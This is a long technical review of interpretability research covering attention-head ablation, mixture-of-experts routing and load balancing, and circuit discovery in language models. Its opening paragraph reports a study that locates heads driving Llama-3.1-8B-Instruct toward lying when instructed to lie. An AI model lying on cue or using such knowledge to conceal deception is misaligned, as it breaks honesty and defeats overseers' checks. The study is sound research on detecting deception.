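Testing heads together avoids some of these problems. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true, after telling it either to be honest or to lie. They then ran the honest prompts with some heads' activations replaced by their averages from the lying prompts. Most heads had little or no effect alone, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. When they replaced the top-ranked heads together, up to 30 at a time (3 per cent of the model's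 heads), a handful produced most of the shift towards lying. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

The attention heads with the largest individual effects may not have the largest effect as a set. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied gender bias in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, using sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she". They replaced some heads' attention patterns with those from the same sentence ending in "he", and measured the relative change in how strongly the model favoured a continuation against the stereotype. The table compares the best of 1,000 random sets, the heads with the largest individual effects, and a set found by searching for the best combination.

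| Model | Share of heads replaced | Best random set | Individually strongest heads | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10% | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 small | 40% | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10% | 0.221 | 0.523 | 0.546 |
| GPT-2 XL | 40% | 0.460 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 0.322 | 0.279 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% | 0.351 | 0.415 | 2.747 |

In GPT-2 small, the jointly chosen set shared about three-fifths of its heads with the individually strongest set, but the two had almost the same effect. Different sets can therefore have nearly the same effect, and finding one doesn't show that the model depends on those particular heads. In Llama 3.2 1B, the individually strongest tenth did worse than the best random set. The effect also kept growing as the search added heads, so a tenth of the heads didn't account for most of it.

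When Yan and colleagues searched over attention heads and MLP neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons. Neurons are far more numerous than heads, and their combined effect was much stronger. A few heads can therefore account for most of the attention blocks' contribution to an effect without accounting for most of the effect across the whole network.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for small sets of heads behind a counting effect in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Their prompts contained 200 letters, each a B or a C, in varying proportions. The counting effect is the change in the model's preference between two answer words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. They searched for heads that removed most of this change when zeroed at the last token and also reproduced it when given activations from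 the other count.

| Order of the letters | Size of count effect | Heads zeroed | Effect removed | Effect removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen ones, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that a narrow effect can be concentrated in a few heads. But the single head that removed 90.6 per cent of a count effect did so where that effect was by far the smallest, and when all the Cs came first, 12 heads, the most the search allowed, still left a third of the effect. The chosen sets also differed between letter orders, although the task was almost the same.

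### Whole layers

A transformer can still run without one of its layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Some layers matter much more than others. Michel and colleagues reduced each attention layer to a single head, one layer at a time. In BERT, this caused no significant loss in performance for any layer. In the translation model, most layers also needed only one head, but reducing the decoder's last attention layer over the source sentence lowered the model's score by 13.6 BLEU.

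A layer's MLP block may matter even when its attention heads don't. Sheth and colleagues found heads with almost no effect on reasoning in the middle layers of Llama 3. They scored each MLP block by the average importance of the heads in its layer, then removed half of the model's weights on that basis. Accuracy fell from 81.1 to 30.1 per cent on the science questions, which test knowledge as well as reasoning, and from 79.5 to 0.5 per cent on the mathematics problems. Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 428, compared with 56 when they used Wanda to choose the weights. They blamed the way they had scored the MLP blocks. In Mistral, perplexity reached only 10.5 with the same method, so the importance of a layer's heads may predict the importance of its MLP block better in some models than in others.

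### One task or ordinary text

Most of these studies measured how much heads matter for one task, and a head can be essential to a task but unimportant on average. Suppose removing one head raises the loss by 1 on only the 2 per cent of tokens that require copying a name, and removing another raises it by 0.02 on every token. Both removals raise the average loss by 0.02, but only the first head would stand out in a study of names. Real heads somewhat resemble the first, since Rushing and Nanda found that a head's large direct contributions occur on few tokens. They therefore measured much of its self-repair on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most.

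Attention heads can rank differently in importance when scored on general text than when scored on a specific task. When Sheth and colleagues scored Llama 3's and Mistral's heads on Wikipedia articles instead of reasoning problems, the pruned models predicted text about as well but tended to do worse on mathematics and science. Changing the subject matter within one task makes less difference. Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between heads' effects on two kinds of text, and the most important heads tended to be the same for both.

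Li and colleagues tested whether heads chosen for one task matter for a related one. They chose eight heads using letter-counting prompts with yes-or-no answers, then removed them from Pythia-410M and measured its accuracy at identifying which of two statements more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for eight heads chosen using the reports. The two tasks therefore depend partly on the same heads, though these heads may only help the model write "yes" or "no".

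## Do networks that route their own computation spend it unevenly?

Some language models run only a few of their parts on each token, so their arithmetic can be uneven in a way that a dense network's can't. Developers usually train these models to spread the work evenly. The load is sometimes close to even across broad collections of text, but a few parts can do much more than the rest on a single subject or language. Most of the busiest parts change when the text changes.

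### How a router allocates arithmetic

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP block with many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, write the calculation as

g = softmax(xW)

output = Σ gᵢ × MLPᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest gᵢ

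Here x is the token's vector and W is a matrix with one column per expert. If four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, only the first two run, and the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 of them per token.

The experts in a layer are normally the same size, so an expert's share of the routed tokens is also its share of the experts' computation. Each token still uses the same amount of computation, because it is routed to a fixed number of experts, k.

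### Collapse and balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes. If one expert scores slightly higher at the start, it receives more tokens, improves faster and scores higher still, while the others barely learn.

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a model without balancing the load across its experts. In the first layer, all tokens initially went to one expert. A second expert later received some, but the others stayed almost unused. The model also predicted text less well than one trained with balancing, so the idle experts were wasted capacity.

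The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

balancing loss = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. The table shows the penalty for four experts when each token goes to one expert and each Pᵢ equals fᵢ.

| Share of tokens per expert | Balancing loss |
|---|---|
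| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.08 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 |

Developers commonly multiply this penalty by 0.01 before adding it. In the second row, the penalty pushes down the busy expert's probability seven times as hard as each other expert's.

Batch size affects what the penalty discourages. Suppose two of the four experts process only mathematics and the other two only law. In a batch with equal amounts of both, the load is even and the penalty is 1. In a batch of only mathematics, the penalty is 2, so training discourages the specialisation. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that early models such as OpenMoE calculated the penalty over small batches, while Qwen3 calculates it over the whole training batch.

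*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) balances the load without a penalty by adding a bias to each expert's score. The bias affects only whether the expert is selected. Training lowers it for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. *Function Over Form* (2026) found that this method made the load nearly even, whereas a penalty that only pushed the experts' weights apart left a severely skewed load with an exponential tail. An even load in a trained model is therefore partly a result of the balancing method, so it is weak evidence of how the work would divide without balancing.

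### The load in trained models

Muennighoff and colleagues' OLMoE-1B-7B runs 8 of 64 experts per token, so an even load would give each expert 12.5 per cent of tokens. The load was close to even on general web text, but on scientific papers one expert in the first layer received nearly every token. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) similarly reports that experts in one layer were used fairly evenly over 122 prompts, each running between 800 and 1,400 times, but that a single prompt used mainly a small subset of them.

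Some larger models use their experts much less evenly. In *Patterns behind Chaos*, Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025) recorded which experts four models used on more than 24,000 requests. The models had 235 billion to 1 trillion weights. In one layer of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, some experts ran over 16 times as often as the average. Maverick sends each token to one of 128 routed experts, so each of these busy experts processed more than an eighth of the tokens in that layer, and at most seven experts can have been that busy.

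Which experts were busiest depended partly on the text. Across 57 exam subjects in English, a few experts in that layer were always popular, while the popularity of others varied by subject. With Chinese versions of the questions, five or six experts were popular across subjects, but only two of them were among the most popular in English.

Pairs of experts are also used unevenly. In DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, the most common 10 per cent of pairs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of joint selections. Two frequently used experts will often be selected together by chance, so a common pair doesn't necessarily work together. DeepSeek also restricts which groups of experts a token can use, to reduce communication between machines. In OLMoE-1B-7B, Muennighoff and colleagues found few strongly linked pairs.

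In Mixtral-8x7B, the most-used quarter of expert pairs handle just over 60 per cent of tokens, which *CRISP* (2026) calls a "clear power-law pattern". But eight experts form only 28 pairs per layer, far too few to distinguish a power law from other plausible distributions.

### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest in this literature to making the strong claim. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, they argue that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates each layer whatever the subject. They grouped exam questions into nine domains and averaged the router's weights within each. From the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains, they chose those that best combined a high average rank with a stable one. These committees had one to five members and held up to 70.5 per cent of a layer's routing weight. The top-k sets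 of different domains overlapped by 87 per cent on average, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either.

The overlap is the important result, because the concentration figures follow largely from the design of the models. The 70.5 per cent belonged to four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six per token. Four of six equally weighted experts would hold 67 per cent. The Gini coefficients are also close to what one would get if the same k experts shared all the weight equally and the rest received none:

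| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Reported Gini coefficient | Gini coefficient with k equal experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, the model is about to write an answer letter at that point, whatever the subject. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. The committee may therefore consist partly of experts for answering multiple-choice questions.

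A second test, on web text in ten languages, supports this caution. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but most of the experts on them were different. Of the 28 committee places listed for web text, only 8 belong to experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer. About one would match by chance, so the two sets of committees share some core experts, but this core is much smaller than either set.

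The committees seem to matter for answering exam questions. When the researchers blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking random experts or equally busy experts outside the committee.

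Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that measurements of expert use can depend heavily on when they are taken. In its last layers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The patterns of expert use diverged once the model began to write an answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but raised it substantially on generated answers. The researchers suggest that the patterns are similar at first because this model begins its responses with the same few tokens whatever the question.

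### Super experts

A few experts are indispensable even if the router seldom selects them. Su and colleagues defined "super experts" as those with extremely large outputs in the layers where massive activations form. They found 3 among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 10 in DeepSeek-R1, 2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1 in Mixtral-8x7B. The same experts qualified on web text, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, and both before and after the models' final stages of training.

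The researchers measured the effect of these experts by skipping them whenever the router selected them, then comparing the scores with those from skipping the same number of random experts in the same layers. Each score is an average over several tests.

| Model | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, step-by-step reasoning | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
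| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, step-by-step reasoning | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Without its super experts, Qwen3 repeated itself until it reached the length limit on nearly every mathematics problem. Its massive activations disappeared, and attention to the first token fell by about 90 per cent. The super experts may therefore supply a constant that the rest of the network needs, as massive activations do in dense models. Replacing the experts' outputs with their averages would test this, but Su and colleagues didn't report doing so.

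Super experts and standing committees are different sets, at least in Qwen3-30B-A3B. None of its three super experts appears among the committee members listed for the first four layers. The router gives super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token, while the committees were identified from the last token. *What Gets Activated* (2026) similarly separates experts that favour a domain from "driver" experts with a strong causal effect, and finds that tokens early in a sentence are more likely to trigger the drivers. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports pruning experiments showing that an expert's importance can't be reliably judged by how often it runs.

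### Different neurons inside the same experts

*RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the features that predict an expert's selection fall into about 11 clusters, so calling one a mathematics expert would leave out most of what it responds to. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports at least one mathematics expert in each of ten models. Such findings of specialisation by subject may therefore conflict less with the idea of a standing committee than they seem to.

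Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these results by looking at neurons. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation, its expert's routing weight and the length of its outgoing weights, and combining the results over all tokens. They selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer of six models, for text including chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

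Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of the neurons that contributed most, depending on the model. Samples from different domains shared only 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. Most of the neurons specific to one domain were in 13 to 23 per cent of the experts, but those experts also held neurons specific to other domains. A router can therefore select the same expert for two subjects even though different neurons in that expert contribute most to each.

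This is better evidence about the strong claim than the committee study, because it covers more models and compares whole documents instead of single tokens. It ranks neurons by the size of their contributions, but ablations confirmed that the models rely on each domain's top neurons.

### Spending more on some tokens than others

Mixture-of-experts models usually vary which weights a token uses but not how many. Other designs vary how much computation each token gets. In the mixture-of-depths model that Raposo and colleagues describe, each routed block has a fixed capacity, such as half the tokens in a text. A router scores every token, and the highest-scoring ones go through the block's attention and MLP while the rest skip both. With ten such blocks at half capacity, the average token passes through five, but one token could pass through all ten and another through none. In early-exit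 models, by contrast, some tokens stop at an intermediate layer, so early layers process more tokens than later ones.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Meituan that includes "zero-computation" experts. The router selects 12 experts per token, and training keeps the average number that do perform computation at 8. The standard deviation of this number across tokens rose to 3 during training. It would be about 1.6 if each choice were an independent draw with the same average, so the router had learned to give some tokens noticeably more computation than others.

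Over the whole network, computation varies moderately between tokens. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a smaller version, LongCat-Flash-Lite, uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion weights per token, so the maximum is about 1.6 times the minimum. Images may allow larger reductions in computation, since *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) notes that they often contain many more redundant tokens than text.

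### Does good prediction require concentration?

Researchers can't easily tell whether a dense model depends on the concentration they find in it. Routed models allow a more direct test, because developers can train the same design with and without a penalty on uneven use. Muennighoff and colleagues made this comparison, and the model with the penalty predicted better. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that such penalties may work against a natural tendency towards a central group of experts and make training less efficient, but they studied only finished models.

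Muennighoff and colleagues also tested a design that concentrates some computation by sending every token through a shared expert. Each token used that expert plus 3 of 31 others, and the model did slightly worse than one in which each token used any 4 of 32 experts. DeepSeek's models use shared experts and perform well, so the design is compatible with strong performance, but these comparisons provide no evidence that a model needs a shared expert.

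The tests concern whole experts, each of which contains many neurons (1,024 in OLMoE-1B-7B). Even if the load is balanced across experts, a few neurons inside each could still produce most of its output. Balancing also doesn't affect the attention heads, which process every token.

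## How small is the circuit behind a single behaviour?

A language model can often perform a simple task with a tiny fraction of its parts working normally. Published circuits include one with 26 attention heads that chooses between two names and one with about 200 neurons that makes a verb agree with its subject. These sizes depend heavily on which parts researchers count and how they disable the rest. They are also weak evidence about whether a few circuits dominate the whole network.

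### How researchers find a circuit

The search begins with a task that has a clear right answer and a metric for how well the model performs it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two names. Each sentence has a corrupted version with a different right answer. In the example, Mary becomes the one who gives the drink, so the right answer changes from Mary to John.

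The most direct way to score a part is patching. Researchers run the model on the original sentence, replace the part's activation with its activation on the corrupted sentence, and measure how far the metric falls. This takes a separate run for every part, so they often estimate the effects from gradients instead:

estimated effect = (original activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original sentence and 1 on the corrupted one, and the metric's gradient is 0.2, its estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with the same activation on both sentences has an estimated effect of zero, even if that activation is high.

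Researchers then keep the highest-scoring parts or connections, ablate everything else and measure how much of the performance remains. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the performance, and a higher threshold would have given larger circuits.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores:

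faithfulness = (circuit alone − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

completeness = (circuit removed − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Each term is the metric's value under that condition. Suppose the right verb leads the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 with the circuit alone and 0.85 with the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.1, compared with 1 and 0 for a perfect circuit.

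### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit performs the task with John and Mary, which researchers call indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in GPT-2 small in 2022. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including the backup heads described earlier. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer a final group of heads away from "John", so that those heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

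The circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's heads. The figure drops to 1.1 per cent if each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence, because most of the heads matter at only a few positions. Neither figure includes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left intact.

Tigges and colleagues found much the same procedure in the Pythia models. Pythia-160M also has 144 heads, and their diagram of its circuit includes 14. The heads in the circuit changed during training, but the procedure stayed the same. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. Larger models tended to have circuits with more parts. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9 on four tasks, but this is based on only five model sizes.

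### Circuits made of neurons

Circuits can also consist of units smaller than attention heads. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits made of individual MLP neurons. The task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, sometimes with another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, the researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs by replacing the activations of neurons outside it with their averages.

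About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These figures count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, or about 2.75 million candidates in a six-token sentence, and 200 is about 0.007 per cent of those candidates.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of the activations of an MLP block's neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the block's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. The model and the task were the same, so the difference came entirely from the choice of unit. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates, and they found that this was partly why many researchers had believed neuron circuits would be much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder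 latents.

An improved form of gradient attribution closed the remaining gap. It treats some quantities, such as attention proportions and the scaling factors in RMSNorm, as constants when calculating gradients. With this method, neuron circuits in Llama were as small and faithful as circuits made of latents, and neuron circuits in two Gemma 2 models came close.

The circuit looks less compact when one counts its connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. The neuron count also excludes the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb.

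Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions were clearly relevant. These 23 formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

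### Models trained to have small circuits

Training can make circuits much smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models in which most weights are zero. Unlike per-input sparsity, this removes the same connections on every input. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, lowering the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

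The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data.

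Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. This held at every level of task loss the researchers tried. Circuit size therefore depends on how a model was trained, even when its overall ability is the same.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, so it is much smaller than a head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the sign of another neuron's activation indicates which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, so these components may also contribute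 to other behaviours.

The method has been hard to scale. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics cards process scattered weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

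OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes making training more efficient and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

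### Circuits that the full model may not use

Pruning finds parts that can perform a task, but the full model may perform it in another way. A replication with small weight-sparse models trained on simple stories found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. It also found circuits that didn't match the full model's computation.

In one test, the models had learned to write "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one. Pruning could also produce a circuit that wrote "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for this nonsense task had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The full model was not trained to do the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

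Another test used sentences about two people, in which the missing pronoun referred to the first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time. But many of the circuits that had met the pruning target almost always chose the wrong pronoun, so they can't have captured how the full model performed the task.

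Ablating many parts at once can also conceal their importance. Suppose two parts outside a circuit add 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, although ablating either alone would change it by 3. A search through thousands of parts can find many such cancellations. Ablating random subsets of the parts outside the circuit would help expose these cancellations.

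Normalisation can also make a small circuit look better, because it magnifies what remains after ablation, as it does in self-repair. When the replication fixed the scaling factors at their full-model values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't show that sparse training fails to simplify a model. The replication also set ablated activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. With averages, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes.

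Gao and colleagues also found that deleting only the nodes in their circuits from the unpruned models severely damaged performance. They used one circuit to predict how the full model would fail. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

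This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a low loss after pruning, but the researchers studied only three circuits this closely. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In part of that test, each activation outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text, instead of being fixed at its average. A published circuit size is therefore best read as the number of parts that can perform the task under a particular ablation, and the model may normally use more.

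### How ablation changes the score

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much the choice of ablation matters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the model should write D. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, removing connections between heads and MLP blocks whenever this barely changed the output. For each model, they ran the search three times on each of five word groups, four based on how common the words were and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits in total.

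The researchers then took the core of connections shared by the circuits for all five word groups and added the connections found only in one group's circuit. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this added on that group's words, for each method of ablating the remaining connections.

| Model | Activations from a corrupted prompt | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 30 | 40 | 13 |
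| Pythia-410M | 45 | 36 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 51 | 43 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 76 | 14 | 0.4 |

In Pythia-1.4B, whether the same connections seem essential or useless depends on the ablation used. Zeroing disrupted the three largest models so much that their accuracy fell to near chance, so the last column provides little evidence about whether the added connections are useful.

The choice of which connections to keep had an even larger effect. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in a circuit, including those the search didn't select. In Pythia-1.4B, the core reached about 12 per cent accuracy when the researchers kept only the selected connections, and about 97 per cent when they kept all the outgoing ones.

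The size of the circuit found also depends on the search method. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found by removing connections had an accuracy of 88 per cent. Circuits of the same size found with the gradient method that Tigges and colleagues used had an accuracy of 2 per cent, and that method needed five times as many connections to reach 60 per cent.

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues formally tested whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, contained everything responsible for it and had no unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the indirect-object circuit fails on some ordinary inputs, and that a circuit can score well on average but fail on individual prompts.

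### Different circuits with equal performance

Several sets of connections can perform a task equally well, so a task may not have a single correct circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for the same word group. Yet each circuit performed about as well on the examples used to find the others. If two routes carry the same information, a search can remove either one, and small differences between examples can determine which. Self-repair depends on similar redundancy.

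The circuits still had much in common. In the four larger models, the researchers expanded the core to include every connection found for at least three of the five word groups. This closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits. The core also contained many heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence, the two kinds needed for copying. The shared connections are therefore probably a real feature of the model, while many of the others in a single circuit could be replaced.

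A single task can also involve several computations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in only one direction. This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than failure in both directions would be, because one circuit may contain the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between common and rare words, which they attributed to the circuits for rare words being larger.

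Arora and colleagues estimated how neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B affected its output on 10,000 addition problems. One neuron in layer 28 contributed when the sum ended in 2 and almost never otherwise. Other neurons did the same for other final digits. A circuit for addition in general would therefore need many neurons that each make no difference to most sums.

### From small circuits to dominant circuits

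Even a perfectly faithful circuit describes only one behaviour. Imagine two networks, each with 10,000 neurons and 100 equally frequent behaviours. In both, every behaviour has a circuit of 100 neurons. No two circuits in network A share a neuron. In network B, 90 neurons belong to every circuit, and the other 10 in each circuit belong to it alone.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each circuit | 100 | 100 |
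| Share of neurons needed for one behaviour | 1% | 1% |
| Neurons needed for at least one behaviour | 10,000 | 1,090 |
| Share of all uses supplied by the busiest 1% of neurons | 1% | 90% |

A researcher who studied a single behaviour would find the same circuit size in both networks. They would have to compare many circuits to see that a few neurons dominate network B.

If a model has a very large number of behaviours, their circuits must overlap, but they need not share the same few neurons. For example, if Llama 3.1 8B had a million behaviours, each with a circuit of 100 neurons, and these circuits were spread evenly over the model, each neuron would belong to about 218 circuits. It would therefore matter to only about 0.02 per cent of the behaviours.

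A circuit can also dominate without sharing any neurons, if its behaviour is common enough. If one of network A's behaviours occurred on half of all inputs, the 100 neurons behind it would account for half of all uses. To measure concentration across inputs, we therefore need to know which parts each behaviour uses, how often it occurs and how much it reduces the loss. Circuit studies rarely provide all of this information, because researchers choose tasks that have clear answers rather than ones that represent ordinary text.

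Some circuits overlap considerably. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for identifying an object's colour shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. But a head is a large unit and can carry different information for different tasks.

The usual methods can also miss parts that every behaviour needs. Patching from a corrupted prompt has no effect on a part that behaves the same on the original and corrupted prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that must track whether a variable holds text or a set. Both prompts use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing activations with averages likewise misses constant signals such as massive activations.

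Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons that appeared in their circuits for every dataset, often at many token positions. They removed them by hand because neurons that are always active didn't seem informative about a specific task. That is reasonable when explaining a single behaviour, such as naming a state capital, but it excludes the neurons most likely to be shared across behaviours.

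## Are the same few mechanisms used on most inputs?

The two most direct tests so far both found mechanisms that matter on a large share of a language model's inputs, but neither shows that these few mechanisms account for most of the model's computation. One test divides a small model's weights into thousands of simple pieces and estimates which pieces each prediction depends on. The other searches a much larger model for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts.

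### Dividing the weights into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the first method, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Half of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. VPD doesn't take neurons or attention heads as its units. It writes each weight matrix W in a trained network as a sum:

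W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. Given an input vector x, it takes the dot product of v and x and outputs u multiplied by the result. It therefore responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output, which makes it a rank-one matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that are in superposition. Δ is the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

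A second neural network estimates the causal importance, g, of every subcomponent at every position in a text. An importance of 1 means that removing the subcomponent there would change the output, and 0 means that it would not. To check these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

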